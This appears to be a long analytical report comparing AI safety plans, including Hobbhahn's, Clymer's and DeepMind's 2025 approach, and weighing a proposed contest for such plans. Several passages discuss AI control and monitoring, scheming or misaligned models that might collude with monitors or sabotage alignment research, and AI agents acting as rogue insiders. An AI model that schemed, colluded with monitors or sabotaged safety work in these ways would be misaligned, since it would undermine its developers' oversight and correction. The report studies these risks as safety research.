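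Another reader raised a question the post doesn't answer: if the plan worked and the lab had an aligned AI system, what would stop a different developer from building an unaligned one? The Chinese lab DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing any weights. The reader inferred that a successful lab would have about nine weeks to make sure nobody else built something dangerous. That is less than the three-month delay in Hobbhahn's question, so a lab that used all three months might no longer have a lead.

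Two readers disagreed about whether to plan for a world in which AI progress comes mainly from better algorithms. One was about 80 percent confident that it would. Algorithms are much easier to leak than weights because a single employee can explain an idea. The other reader replied that governing AI would be more or less useless in that world, so planners should mostly ignore the possibility. The first didn't want to give up on 80 percent of cases. By the end, the second was suggesting that planners in such a world should put nearly everything into technical safety and defences against attacks such as engineered diseases.

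A commenter called Akash pointed out that the plan left out governments. Hobbhahn had assumed they wouldn't react in time. Akash thought this was reasonable, but it excluded work that might make the American government more likely to step in or to do it well. Akash also thought nobody could be confident that the government would stay out, given how quickly it had passed new security laws after the September 11 attacks. A plan built around governments would have people practise explaining the risks to senior policymakers, settle in advance what the other labs should do if one of them got far ahead, and prepare proposals for a joint international project in case governments suddenly wanted one. Hobbhahn said he would love to see someone write that version.

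The plan also said little about alignment itself. As one reader put it, control works only until it fails, and catching a scheming model helps only if the lab then stops using it, which a lab in a race might not do. Hobbhahn had mentioned a related difficulty, that training a model to resist people who try to talk it out of its safeguards could make it less corrigible, meaning less willing to let its developers correct it. He pointed out that a lab could skip this training for a model that only trusted staff would use.

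The reader wanted to go further and train models only to follow instructions, without ethical principles of their own. But the reader admitted that a lab selling access to its model needs it to refuse some customers, and that training it to refuse them brings back the original difficulty. The reader didn't know how to balance following instructions with refusing them.

### The objection that Hobbhahn accepted

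One reader liked the plan but thought Hobbhahn's write-up was too pessimistic. Taken literally, the post implied that catastrophe was very likely for a lab that kept its model's reasoning readable and faithful and monitored it, but had no other control measures as a backup. The reader couldn't see how anyone could believe that without also expecting the full plan to fail. The reader thought monitoring faithful reasoning would very likely be enough to stop the first automated AI researcher from scheming successfully, although things could still go wrong later.

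Hobbhahn said this was fair. He said he should have written that leaving out one of the measures would raise the risk above the level that he, or humanity, ought to accept, and that this level was far below certain catastrophe.

This exchange shows why the missing risk budget matters. Suppose a backup reduces the chance of catastrophe from 3 percent to 1 percent. The backup is essential if the lab's limit is 1 percent, even though the lab would probably survive without it, but optional if the limit is 5 percent. Hobbhahn hadn't chosen a limit, so calling a measure "absolutely required" meant little more than that he thought it very important. A lab with only three months to spare will probably have to drop something, and his first layer doesn't help it choose what.

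### Which gaps needed a written plan

Several of these problems would probably have come up even if Hobbhahn had not written a plan. When a reader asked how he knew that a model's visible reasoning reflected its real reasons, he agreed that nobody should settle this by common sense. He suggested comparing how a model performs with and without its written reasoning, or after someone has changed the logic in it. Researchers can ask and test that question without a plan for AGI. They can also ask and test whether two monitors miss the same cases, a question that would come up quickly in a decent seminar on monitoring.

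Nobody needed a plan to notice that governments were missing, either. Hobbhahn had stated that assumption openly, and a colleague who favours regulation would have objected to it in conversation. A plain list of projects would have shown the shortage of alignment techniques just as clearly.

Only the conflicts between the plan's parts needed something like a plan to expose them. A researcher who studies visible reasoning may think that doubling the running costs is worthwhile, and a security engineer may think Level 4 is ambitious. Both can be right about their own subject, and the conflict appears only when someone gives both measures to the same lab, with the same deadline and rivals. Exposing such conflicts is the benefit MIRI had claimed for written plans in 2022.

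Hobbhahn said that every section of his post could have been its own 50-page report, but the conflicts were visible in the short version. Perhaps researchers can find this kind of gap with just a sketch, which would take little of their time.

Publishing the plan also seems to have mattered. Hobbhahn thanked eight people for comments, including Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, whose work on AI control he cites. The security problem was still there when the post came out, so if any of them had raised it privately, he hadn't fixed it.

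### Another plan with different priorities

Josh Clymer, another of the eight, published his own plan, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025), four weeks later. He wrote it for an imaginary responsible lab called Magma, which is close to the front of the AI race and cares only about preventing a takeover by AI or by a small group of people. Like Hobbhahn, he assumed that AI could automate AI research within about three years.

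*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* covers some of what readers had found missing from Hobbhahn's post. Magma tries to reduce the danger from other developers as well as its own, for instance by giving them its safety research and preparing to coordinate a slowdown. Clymer also explained that he ranked each measure by how much it improves safety for the resources it takes, whether other labs could use it, and how much it benefits from an early start. Defending the outside world against dangerous AI scored poorly on the last criterion because he expected future AI systems to do much of that work themselves. Some security measures scored well because they depend on slow changes to chips and supply chains.

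His top priorities were to raise awareness of the risks, to prepare to get safety research out of AI systems, and to prepare extreme security. Hobbhahn also put security in his first layer, but he left openness with the public to the second, where he mentioned preparing for AI-run research only briefly and said he hadn't thought it through. So two people who knew each other's thinking and shared most of their assumptions ranked their priorities noticeably differently. Writing a plan may well make the writer choose priorities, but it doesn't give the field a shared set. For that, somebody would have to work out why the rankings differ and persuade people to follow one of them.

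Clymer's plan also exposed a contradiction in one reader's thinking. One of Magma's options is to slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it, partly because the sacrifice would warn the world. The reader realised they believed both that the other labs would just carry on if Magma did this and that Magma should do it immediately, even if it wasn't in the lead. After working through some cases, the reader guessed there might be a 15 percent chance that the most important players would listen if the leading lab shut down and called for help, but thought they would ignore a lab further back. People who would never write a plan can get this benefit from reading one, which takes much less time.

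Clymer also responded to the argument that labs should just fix the safety problems in front of them because the future is too hard to predict. He agreed that planning was difficult but thought it might be necessary, because extreme risks can be hard to see coming and much of the work has to begin years in advance. But starting early doesn't make a lab's guesses more accurate, and a lab that guesses wrong may spend years preparing for the wrong danger.

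### Whether the posts changed anyone's work

Clymer ended by asking readers either to check whether their work was valuable according to his plan and change it if it wasn't, or to write a better plan. If planning sets priorities for the field, we would expect some people to have changed their work after checking it against his plan.

There is no good public evidence that Hobbhahn's post had this effect. None of the commenters said they had changed what they worked on because of it, though most were probably writing too soon to know. More than a dozen later posts link to it, including one on the technical research Open Philanthropy wanted to fund. These links suggest that people with influence read it, but they don't show that anyone moved a grant or dropped a project.

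In January 2025, Hobbhahn wondered in passing whether researchers with little time left should mostly write project proposals for AI systems to carry out later. He developed the idea that April in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, where he argued that using AI for safety work should already be a priority. He wanted labs to prepare tests and procedures before each new model arrived, so they could check it and use it for safety work immediately. He also suggested that funders give a small organisation about $2.5 million to automate one safety technique, and more only if extra computing power reliably improved the results.

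Within four months, Hobbhahn had written a long post about an item from the lower layer of his plan. Writing the plan may have helped to raise the item's priority, but he didn't say so, and he credited conversations with many other people. A commenter on the April post had already been trying to build an organisation to do this kind of work. Like the plan, the April post mostly argues for what people should do, so it is weak evidence of a change in research.

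The effect on planning is easier to see. Clymer's plan links to Hobbhahn's. Hobbhahn had also suggested a prize for the best plan, a reader offered to set one up, and a contest for safety plans followed that summer. He had asked the labs to publish detailed plans too. Google DeepMind published its approach to AGI safety that spring, but a document of that length was presumably well under way before January.

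## Google DeepMind's published approach and the risk of false confidence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which DeepMind published in April 2025, is 145 pages long, including a summary of about ten pages. It has 30 authors, all of whom did the work at DeepMind. They include the first author, Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI safety and alignment team, as well as its head of security and one of its founders. A document of this size from a leading lab is more likely to reassure people than a post like Hobbhahn's, so it is a good test of the complaint that plans give false confidence.

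The team focuses on severe harm, meaning incidents bad enough to harm humanity as a whole. With most technologies, a company can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Shah and his colleagues think this approach is too dangerous for severe harm, so the precautions have to come first. But early precautions are based on little evidence, and some of the research will turn out to be pointless. They compromise by preparing for dangers they can already foresee from the way labs build AI, and deferring the rest. Whether this is sensible depends on five assumptions they list about AI progress.

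### The five assumptions

Shah's team assumes that labs will keep building AI much as they do now, by applying more computing power, more data and better algorithms to systems that learn and search. The team defends this assumption mainly for the years up to 2030. A system that learns needs feedback on whether its actions are good or bad, and people will struggle to give that feedback once the system knows more than they do.

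Much of the research programme follows from this. The team wants to develop amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people to judge AI systems. For instance, two copies of a model might each look for flaws in the other's answers and explain them to a human judge who would otherwise miss them. Because this takes a lot of resources and covers only the situations that come up in training, the team also wants to search for situations in which the model misbehaves and train the model on them. Once the model is in use, a monitor that needs little compute would screen what it does and pass suspicious cases to a better monitor.

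The team also assumes that AI will keep improving after it matches the best people, so its approach doesn't rely on human overseers alone.

The third assumption is that very capable AI may arrive soon, though nobody knows when, so the team wants an "anytime" approach that a lab could put in place quickly. This favours measures that fit into the way labs already train and run models, such as adding a monitor that reads an existing model's output. A new kind of AI with mathematical guarantees of safety might be much safer, but it doesn't qualify because it may not be ready in time. The team thinks slower research of this sort deserves investment too, but not as a leading lab's main approach.

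"Anytime" means that a lab could adopt the measures quickly once somebody had made them work, and in April 2025 some of the important ones didn't work yet. For example, the team hoped to use interpretability to catch models that only pretend to be aligned, but acknowledged that the field couldn't do this.

The fourth assumption is that AI may speed up AI research, which would produce better AI and speed up the research further. The team considers a simple model in which AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. The outcome depends on the returns to research, r, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles. If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, while if r is above 1, each takes less time and growth keeps accelerating.

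Erdil and colleagues, whom the team cites, estimate r at 0.83 (standard error 0.15) for computer chess, the field with the best data. In four other fields the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it overestimate growth, and holds the supply of chips fixed, which makes it underestimate growth. The team concludes only that runaway growth is plausible enough to prepare for, and that AI systems may have to take on more of the safety work if it happens.

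The approach depends most on its last assumption, approximate continuity, which is that AI won't become much more capable in a single jump, relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into it. The team can accept surprises that aren't too large, frequent or general. If the assumption holds, a lab can test its safeguards on each new model, find the flaws while they are still survivable, and leave much more powerful systems for later. The evidence for continuity is decent but imprecise. In one study the team cites, researchers predicted scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computing power and were off by up to 20 percentage points.

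Continuity in this sense does not guarantee that progress will be slow in calendar time. Suppose that a lab releases a model every six months and needs four months to test each one and repair its safeguards, so it keeps up. If automated research cuts the gap between releases to three weeks, each model may still be only slightly better than the last, but the lab will fall behind unless it does this work about six times as fast. Shah's team expects AI to speed up safety and capabilities research by similar amounts at first, because both involve tasks such as running experiments and building datasets. If capabilities research speeds up much more, labs may have to invest more in AI-run safety research, but the team defers the question of how to do that.

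The five assumptions don't matter equally. If AI stalls at human level, arrives late, or never speeds up its own development, DeepMind will have prepared for something worse than what happened. If current methods stop producing progress and nothing replaces them, some of the research will have been wasted, but the danger will also have mostly stopped growing. It would be more serious if a different way of building AI took over. The team says that many of its plans would then no longer be appropriate and that it would have to fundamentally reconsider its approach. It also acknowledges that a change that big could bring a sudden jump in capabilities, so the two assumptions that matter most could fail together.

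The team states another important assumption outside its list of five. The measures against misuse depend on dangerous abilities appearing in advanced models whose development is centralised. If people can get the same abilities by combining parts that are each easy to copy, a safeguard on one part achieves little, because an attacker can rebuild that part without the safeguard.

### What the team left out

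Shah and his colleagues sort the risks into four areas and cover two. One is misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, and the other is misalignment, where an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend. They leave out mistakes, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to make much less likely. They also leave out structural risks, which come from the way many people, companies and AI systems interact, and which a single developer can do little about.

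The approach also leaves out governance, which DeepMind calls "equally if not more important" than the technical side. Its safeguards against misuse won't help much if an attacker can switch to a careless company's model. DeepMind defers superintelligence, but suggests that each generation of aligned AI might help align the next, which it calls bootstrapping. Jones had complained in January that plans became vague after alignment, and this one deliberately stops at that point.

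The team doesn't claim to have a complete plan. It describes the approach as exploratory, as "a roadmap rather than a solution" and as a research agenda with many open problems, although one passage refers to "the plans that we outline". A Google spokesperson, speaking to Fortune (2025), called the document "our position paper". The paper has no timetable and doesn't assign tasks to specific people, so it falls well short of an end-to-end plan.

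### The charge of false confidence

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, made this charge about the labs' safety frameworks rather than this paper. She had read the OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind frameworks in full. In *I read every major AI lab's safety plan*, an essay she updated in February 2025, she wrote that the frameworks give the impression of "we've got this", but that a closer reading suggests the labs don't know whether they have.

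She returned to the subject in mid-2025 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)*. She said that a policymaker who sees a company's public commitment with a thick document behind it may assume that the document explains how the company will keep the commitment, which could create a "false sense of security".

The host replied that a very concrete plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. For example, a rule about how much computing power goes into training matters less if labs start improving their models in other ways. Hastings-Woodhouse agreed that nobody could write a plan that was sure to work. She wanted companies to say so openly and to lobby governments to make some of the standards mandatory.

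*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is open to some of the same criticism. Its abstract, which is all that many people will read, doesn't mention that the paper is a research agenda or that important problems remain unsolved. DeepMind's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), begins by describing the company as "prioritizing readiness".

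But readers who reach the section on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, won't find it very reassuring. The team describes four kinds of argument a lab could make about misalignment. The first, for the models of the time, is that they were too weak to do severe harm, but the team thought this might soon stop being true. The second is that the lab would catch a misaligned model in the act, provided that its AI monitors weren't colluding with the model. The third is that training had rewarded the right goal, but the team didn't know how to show that the training had covered enough situations. The fourth is that the lab understood the model well enough to certify it, which the team said was far off.

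The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group that grades AI companies, gave none of them more than a D for existential safety planning in July 2025, according to The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025). That November, the institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) summarised the DeepMind paper at some length but still recorded "No explicit strategy found" for how the company would ensure control or alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same entry. The institute also found no company with a public plan that put numerical bounds on the risk of failure.

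So a long document didn't persuade people who assess such documents for a living. Hastings-Woodhouse was worried about people who don't read them. The danger is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, and she didn't name a policymaker whom a framework had misled.

Fortune also reported a more basic objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, who said that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". If she is right, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether an approach to AGI safety works, however carefully it is written. Google's spokesperson answered that the measures could apply to more than one definition of AGI. That seems fair for a measure like a monitor, which a lab can test on its current models, but less fair for claims about far more capable systems.

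### Dickens's case for breadth

Michael Dickens made a more specific criticism in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, which he drafted soon after DeepMind's paper appeared and finished about a year later. He thought Google's plan was the best he knew of from any leading AI company, but that it was mostly depth-first, his term for fragile plans made of consecutive steps.

He listed eight conditions and said there were many more. Capabilities have to improve at a fairly predictable pace, and there has to be enough time to respond. Somebody has to know which level of capability is dangerous, and the tests have to reveal a model's dangerous abilities.

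His other four conditions concern using AI to align AI. The AI that does the work must be aligned, or easy to catch if it isn't, or safe to use anyway because people can oversee it. It must be useful enough to solve alignment without itself threatening humanity, and alignment must be a problem that an AI short of superintelligence can solve. Google must also devote enough of its computing power to alignment, even though it could use that power more profitably.

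Only the condition about pace is among DeepMind's own five assumptions. The condition about Google's spending poses a different problem because it concerns how the company will behave under pressure, which no experiment on a model can settle.

Dickens somewhat overstates how much the approach depends on AI-run alignment research. Shah's team sees automation as a way to speed up the research rather than as its main aim, and thinks amplified oversight could work on systems moderately more capable than people. But the team calls bootstrapping a key part of safety for superintelligence, so Dickens's last four conditions apply to that later and more dangerous stage.

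He credited DeepMind's approach with some breadth because it has two lines of defence. The company first tries to train an aligned model. In case that fails, it also uses AI control, treating the model like an employee it can't trust.

These defences overlap. The more capable monitors may use amplified oversight, which also supplies the feedback for training. If amplified oversight can't recognise some kind of bad behaviour, training won't remove it and the monitor may not catch it. The second line of defence also can't replace bootstrapping. As Shah's team points out, preventing a misaligned model from doing severe damage doesn't make it try its best to align its successor, and sabotage is hard to spot in novel research.

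Dickens wanted plans to branch into backup actions, and thought the first few branches mattered most because they cover the most probability. He also wanted some breadth within each part of a plan, but didn't think it necessary to keep adding branches to branches, which soon gets complicated.

A branching version of DeepMind's approach (this report's own illustration) might begin with the assumption that AI progress is gradual. While each model's test results stay close to the forecast, the lab carries on as the paper describes. If a model does far better than the forecast, the lab stops training, cuts the model off from its internal systems and doesn't resume until outside testers have examined it. If a rival has a similar model and won't stop, the lab takes its evidence to governments and asks them to make everyone stop. The last branch is the least likely to work, but it doesn't require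 progress to be gradual or the lab to be ahead.

His model of breadth was a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who work on AI governance. They considered four ways the future might go and how each could end well. They preferred the one they call "Off Switch and Halt", and Dickens took their report to imply that it depended on the fewest conditions. He added in a footnote that what counts is the probability of all the conditions holding together, not how many there are. That matters here, since a halt might need little except international agreement and still be a long shot. (Later plans branch on political conditions like this one.)

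Dickens asked companies to publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed. He also wanted laws requiring them to have plans for a list of scenarios, such as fast and slow takeoffs.

### How much a second plan adds

A hypothetical example shows why breadth could be valuable. Suppose a plan needs five independent assumptions to hold, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the plan is more likely to fail than to work even though each assumption is likely to be true.

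A second plan could rest on five different assumptions with the same odds and be independent of the first. Each plan would fail about 67 percent of the time. Both would fail about 45 percent of the time (0.67 × 0.67), so the chance that at least one works would be about 55 percent.

Two plans for the same problem will usually share some assumptions, and if a shared one is false, both plans fail. If they share k of their five assumptions, the chance that at least one plan works is 0.8ᵏ × (1 − (1 − 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ)²).

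| Assumptions in common | Chance that at least one plan works | Gain over a single plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 22 points |
| 1 | 52% | 19 points |
| 2 | 49% | 16 points |
| 3 | 45% | 12 points |
| 4 | 39% | 7 points |
| 5 | 33% | none |

When the plans share four assumptions, the second plan is only a backup for the fifth assumption. It still adds about 7 points, which may be worthwhile if the backup takes little work. A backup helps more when it covers the weakest assumption. If one of the five assumptions has only a 50 percent chance of holding, a single plan works about 20 percent of the time. Adding an independent backup for that assumption, also with a 50 percent chance, raises this to about 31 percent. A backup with an 80 percent chance for one of the stronger assumptions raises it only to about 25 percent.

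Real assumptions are rarely independent. If the five in a single plan tend to hold or fail together, the plan does better than 33 percent, and in the extreme case where they all stand or fall as one, it works 80 percent of the time. But the same kind of link between two plans makes the second less valuable. A backup for DeepMind's approach that also took current methods for granted would be useless against a change in how labs build AI. (A failed plan doesn't have to mean a catastrophe, of course, since people would presumably improvise.)

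### The case for stating assumptions anyway

Critics can do this sort of analysis only if someone writes down the assumptions. A lab that publishes nothing still relies on some view of how fast AI will improve and whether its tests work, but outsiders have to guess it. Dickens pointed out that DeepMind's paper explicitly assumes AI will not improve in large jumps, and said it was good that the team had been open about this. He worked out other conditions from the text. Those conditions would have been just as doubtful if DeepMind had kept its approach private, but they would have been much harder for him to identify.

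MIRI's 2022 point that a project needs to write down its own assumptions also applies to DeepMind's staff. One of the team's methods is the alignment stress test, in which a group tries to show that an assumption in an alignment plan is false.

This is a good answer to Dickens, and he would probably accept it, since he wants companies to publish more plans. It is only a partial answer to Hastings-Woodhouse, because a minister who hears that Google has 145 pages on AGI safety won't look up the assumptions on page 20. A company can fix that fairly easily by putting its weakest assumption in the abstract and saying what happens if it is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse didn't want the labs to stop publishing either, and said she was grateful that the frameworks existed.

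A list of assumptions can also create some false confidence if it looks complete. A reader could check DeepMind's five assumptions, agree with all of them and feel that they had checked the approach. But they would have spent much of their effort on assumptions that do little harm if false, and might never have asked whether Google will pay for the safety research when it is needed.

### What DeepMind has changed since

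In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call the paper "the best place to read our overarching vision". They say that their published planning documents have been very useful for organising the team's work and keeping it directed at the right goals. This is better evidence that planning sets priorities than Hobbhahn's remark in a comment thread, because a whole team had been using the paper for more than a year. But they are judging their own work, and they don't name a project that they started or dropped because of the planning documents.

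The team used to avoid the everyday alignment problems of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works on them directly, partly because the next few Gemini models might drive AI research. It is also preparing for the possibility that people will no longer be able to follow a model's reasoning by reading it.

In June 2026 the company added a 35-page roadmap, labelled v0.1, for the second line of defence. The roadmap treats AI agents as potential rogue insiders and sets out about 15 ways to limit the harm they could do, according to Kahn's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

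The roadmap adds detail to the 2025 paper's outline of what to do if alignment fails, but there is less sign of a plan for what to do if continuity fails. Shah and Farquhar mention that the team helped the research group Epoch AI develop a measure of overall AI capabilities, mainly so that people could tell if progress was accelerating. They don't say what DeepMind would do if the measure showed a sudden jump.

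## The proposed contest for safety plans and its cost in researchers' time

DeepMind pays a team to write its planning documents, but hardly anyone outside the labs has that job. In July 2025 Peter Gebauer, who managed AI governance research at ERA, an organisation in Cambridge, proposed offering prizes for plans. In *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans*, he asked how the world could reach a good outcome if AGI arrived within two to four years and nobody made a major safety breakthrough first. Hobbhahn had asked a similar question in January. Gebauer included a budget, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how much research time a large planning exercise would take.

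### What Gebauer wanted to pay for

Under the proposal, entrants had to open with a summary of 200 to 400 words. They then had to explain how developers would overcome the technical difficulties of building safe transformative AI (AI that radically changes society), and how people would overcome the social and political ones. They also had to describe which uses of AI would come first, how the world would change, and how people would either get safely through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, or coordinate to avoid one. Finally, they had to name the biggest uncertainties and weak points in their plan, which would have partly addressed the complaint about false confidence.

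Gebauer also hoped for practical details such as sample timelines, team structures, estimated costs and a division between essential and desirable elements. People could also enter one part of a plan or a criticism of somebody else's. He suggested starting points on his page on Manifund, a crowdfunding site: DeepMind's paper for the technical side, and the report by Barnett and Scher that Dickens had liked for the governance side. The contest's rules were looser than BlueDot's checklist, since entrants only had to touch on each subject. That was probably wise, because Jones had found no plan that met the checklist.

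The proposed contest had three possible budgets. The smallest was $50,000 to $75,000, with a first prize of $10,000 to $14,000. For about $100,000, Gebauer could roughly double the prizes and pay the judges more. For about $250,000, he could offer a first prize of $40,000 to $50,000 and hold a retreat where the winners would improve their plans.

Under Gebauer's proposal, reviewers would first remove entries that fell below a minimum standard. Two judges would then score each finalist with a common scoring guide, without knowing who had written it, and the organisers would adjust the scores for harsh and generous judges. Senior researchers who were nervous about entering could do so anonymously, and only the finalists' or winners' plans would become public. Gebauer worried that people might hold back useful work until the contest opened, so he wanted to give prizes for recently published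 plans too. The judges would send the winners comments, with the aim of combining the best parts of several plans.

### The precedents

Gebauer admitted that some contests turn out much better than others. His main example of a successful one was run in early 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, a small research nonprofit. It was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to answer honestly about what it knows, even if people can't check. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, split between 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Gebauer said the entries raised considerations that the organisers had missed in hundreds of hours of thinking about the problem.

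The Alignment Research Center's ELK contest had an advantage that a contest for plans would lack. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, once the organisers had posted a counterexample to an idea, every later entry had to deal with it or be ruled out. Plans for AGI are much harder to refute this way. If a judge objects that China would never agree to some step, the entrant can reply that it might, and neither can prove the other wrong before the deadline.

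Gebauer's other precedent was a 2023 essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. According to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023), the funder wanted new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It paid first prizes of $50,000. The organisers of both precedents had a use for the entries, since one was working on the problem itself and the other had grants to make. Gebauer had no lab, funder or government lined up to act on the winning plan. He set aside $5,000 to $10,000 to publicise the winners, which would help only if it led someone to act differently.

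A less encouraging precedent is the AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019. According to LessWrong, the forum that hosted it, its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. The organisers noted two bottlenecks: the prize had too little prestige and took up too much of their time.

Gebauer wrote a detailed proposal for the prize that Hobbhahn had suggested, but the contest probably never took place. He planned to close entries in late October 2025 and announce winners about a month later, but there is no public sign of entries, judges or winners. The version of his proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum got 18 points and no comments. In March 2026, his Manifund profile listed the contest as his only project and showed a balance of zero, with no offers pending. He could have withdrawn the money rather than never received any, but then one would expect to see a contest.

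### Herd's case for planning now

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who advised Gebauer, made the fullest argument for the contest. He thought the field already had an unspoken plan, which was to study today's models, try to gain time through governance and control, and make an actual plan once AGI is closer and researchers can see what kind of AI they have to align. Herd called this perfectly reasonable unless AGI comes soon, in which case they may never make the actual plan. He also thought people could already see enough of what the first AGI would look like to begin planning. Vaintrob thought nearly the opposite, and a lot of the disagreement about planning is about this point.

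Before he worked on alignment, Herd spent about two decades in cognitive neuroscience, where he was amazed by how little anyone planned for the field as a whole. Scientists followed their local incentives. Funders thought about useful directions, but they typically didn't plan how the whole field would reach a goal by a given date, because that was nobody's job. Herd thought slow and wasteful progress was acceptable in most sciences but not in alignment. He also expected alignment to become an engineering effort, and engineers plan their work.

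Gebauer added that planning is a separate skill, so a good technical researcher isn't necessarily a good strategist. He gave the example of Covid-19, where he thought plans made in advance could have given countries an early warning system, better protective equipment and faster vaccine production.

People are occasionally paid to survey the whole field. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Dickens to review the AI safety landscape and find neglected projects. But he had only three months, and he narrowed the review to political advocacy about AI risk and the welfare of animals after transformative AI arrives. He left technical research to others, partly because many funders were already looking for neglected ideas there. This mostly supports Herd, since even someone hired to survey the whole field didn't have time to do it.

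Herd had read the responses to Hobbhahn's post and thought they contained fairly complete plans for control and interpretability, which help with alignment but can't replace it. He hoped that one entrant would defend the optimistic view that current alignment techniques are good enough because the first AGI will closely resemble the models people already use. He expected that anyone who wrote this argument out in full would find that it failed. He might have been wrong, but the exercise would have been useful either way, because many people rely on some version of this view without stating it.

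### The case for waiting

The unspoken plan, which is to write safety plans later, has some merit. People who plan later will know more about how AGI works and may have test results from early versions, so an hour of their planning should be worth more than an hour of planning now. Waiting also lets researchers do research in the meantime.

Steven Byrnes considered this argument about safety research in general in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*. He agreed that later researchers will be better informed, but thought they would also be desperately short of time, because if they don't deploy AGI soon, someone less careful probably will. Hiring more people won't fix this, since ten times as many people can't do most things ten times as fast. New concepts can take years to work out and more years to win acceptance. Even a researcher who can see a model deceiving people may not know how to stop it,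 or may find that the only solution is to start again with a different kind of AI, which nobody will have time to do.

His reply applies better to research than to plans. Hobbhahn wrote a useful plan in a deliberately low-effort post, and a lab in a hurry could presumably write one in a few weeks. But some of the work the plan calls for, such as securing a data centre against a foreign state, would take longer. So the main reason to plan early is to find the jobs that take years, and much of the rest can wait. Byrnes himself endorsed a similar compromise, in which people do some safety work now, leave some for the endgame and plan for both.

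### Herd's answers to two objections

Some people object that planning wastes the time of the field's most valuable researchers. Herd answered that nobody can plan well without really understanding the technical problems. He seems to have meant that the time isn't wasted, because planning makes researchers think harder about the problems they are supposed to be solving. He is probably partly right, given how many flaws Hobbhahn found in his own plan by writing it. But his answer also means that a good plan takes up the time of the most valuable researchers, which is what the objectors were worried about.

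Some people complained that there were already too many plans. Herd replied that the existing ones were bad and hadn't made anyone think carefully about the situation they were in. This reply is hard to test, because he could say the same of any plan that failed to help. It is also hard to reconcile with a contest that expected about 100 entries, most of which would presumably have been bad too.

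Herd could reply with a saying he liked, usually credited to Eisenhower, that plans are worthless but planning is everything. If he is right, the contest would mainly have benefited the 100 people who had to think a plan through, including the ones who lost. It would then matter a lot who entered, and less whether anybody followed the winning plan.

### What the contest would have cost

Gebauer's smallest budget has three reviewers spending 30 minutes on each of 100 entries. That is 150 hours, or $7,500 at his rate of $50 an hour. The larger budgets allow 45 minutes and three to five reviewers per entry, or 225 to 375 hours. At the same rate this should cost $11,250 to $18,750, but Gebauer wrote $18,000 to $25,000, so he either made a mistake or included something he didn't list. He also budgeted 390 hours for running the contest, at 15 hours a week for 26 weeks.

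He didn't estimate how long people would spend writing, which would take more time than any other part of the contest. The contest on eliciting latent knowledge gives some idea. One experienced researcher needed about five hours to learn the problem and one more to produce a rough proposal. Another person, who had little technical training, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000 if the rules had allowed it. A plan for AGI covers more ground, so suppose that each entry takes 40 hours. The entrants then spend 4,000 hours writing, almost nine-tenths of the contest's total of 4,540 hours (with the smallest budget's 150 hours of review).

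A count of AI safety organisations in September 2025 found the equivalent of about 600 people working full time on technical safety and 500 on other work, such as policy. It left out many people at universities and elsewhere, so the field is probably larger. Assuming the 1,100 counted each work 1,800 hours a year, they work 1.98 million hours in total, and the contest would use 0.23 percent of that.

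To make up within a year for the research time it uses, the contest would have to move enough people to better projects to make the field's work that year 0.23 percent more valuable. That gain equals about two and a half people's work. Five people would be enough if moving made each of them 50 percent more productive.

Two of these assumptions favour the contest, because an hour of a strong researcher's time is worth more than an average hour and most contests don't change what anyone works on. The table shows the result if each hour spent by entrants and reviewers is worth five ordinary hours, and then if there is also only a one in ten chance that the contest has any effect. Both figures are guesses.

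| Hours to write an entry | Total hours | Improvement needed, all hours equal | Improvement needed, entrants' and reviewers' hours worth five | The same, if there is a one in ten chance of any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,540 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 40 | 4,540 | 0.23% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 100 | 10,540 | 0.53% | 2.6% | 26% |

The last column gives the improvement needed in the cases where the contest has an effect. A contest seems unlikely to make a whole field 11 percent more productive, though one that exposed a fatal gap might be worth that much. An improvement of 0.23 percent is quite plausible. Whether anyone changes their work as a result of the contest matters at least as much as the number of hours it takes, and there is little evidence that Hobbhahn's post led anyone to do so.

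The benefit might also last less than a year. If the winning plan goes out of date after three months, the field has to improve four times as much during those months to make up for the time spent, or 0.9 percent instead of 0.23 percent. The calculation counts every hour of writing as time lost to the field, but some of those hours would come from outsiders or from people's weekends. The person who spent 20 to 30 hours on latent knowledge said that a good amount of it had felt like leisure.

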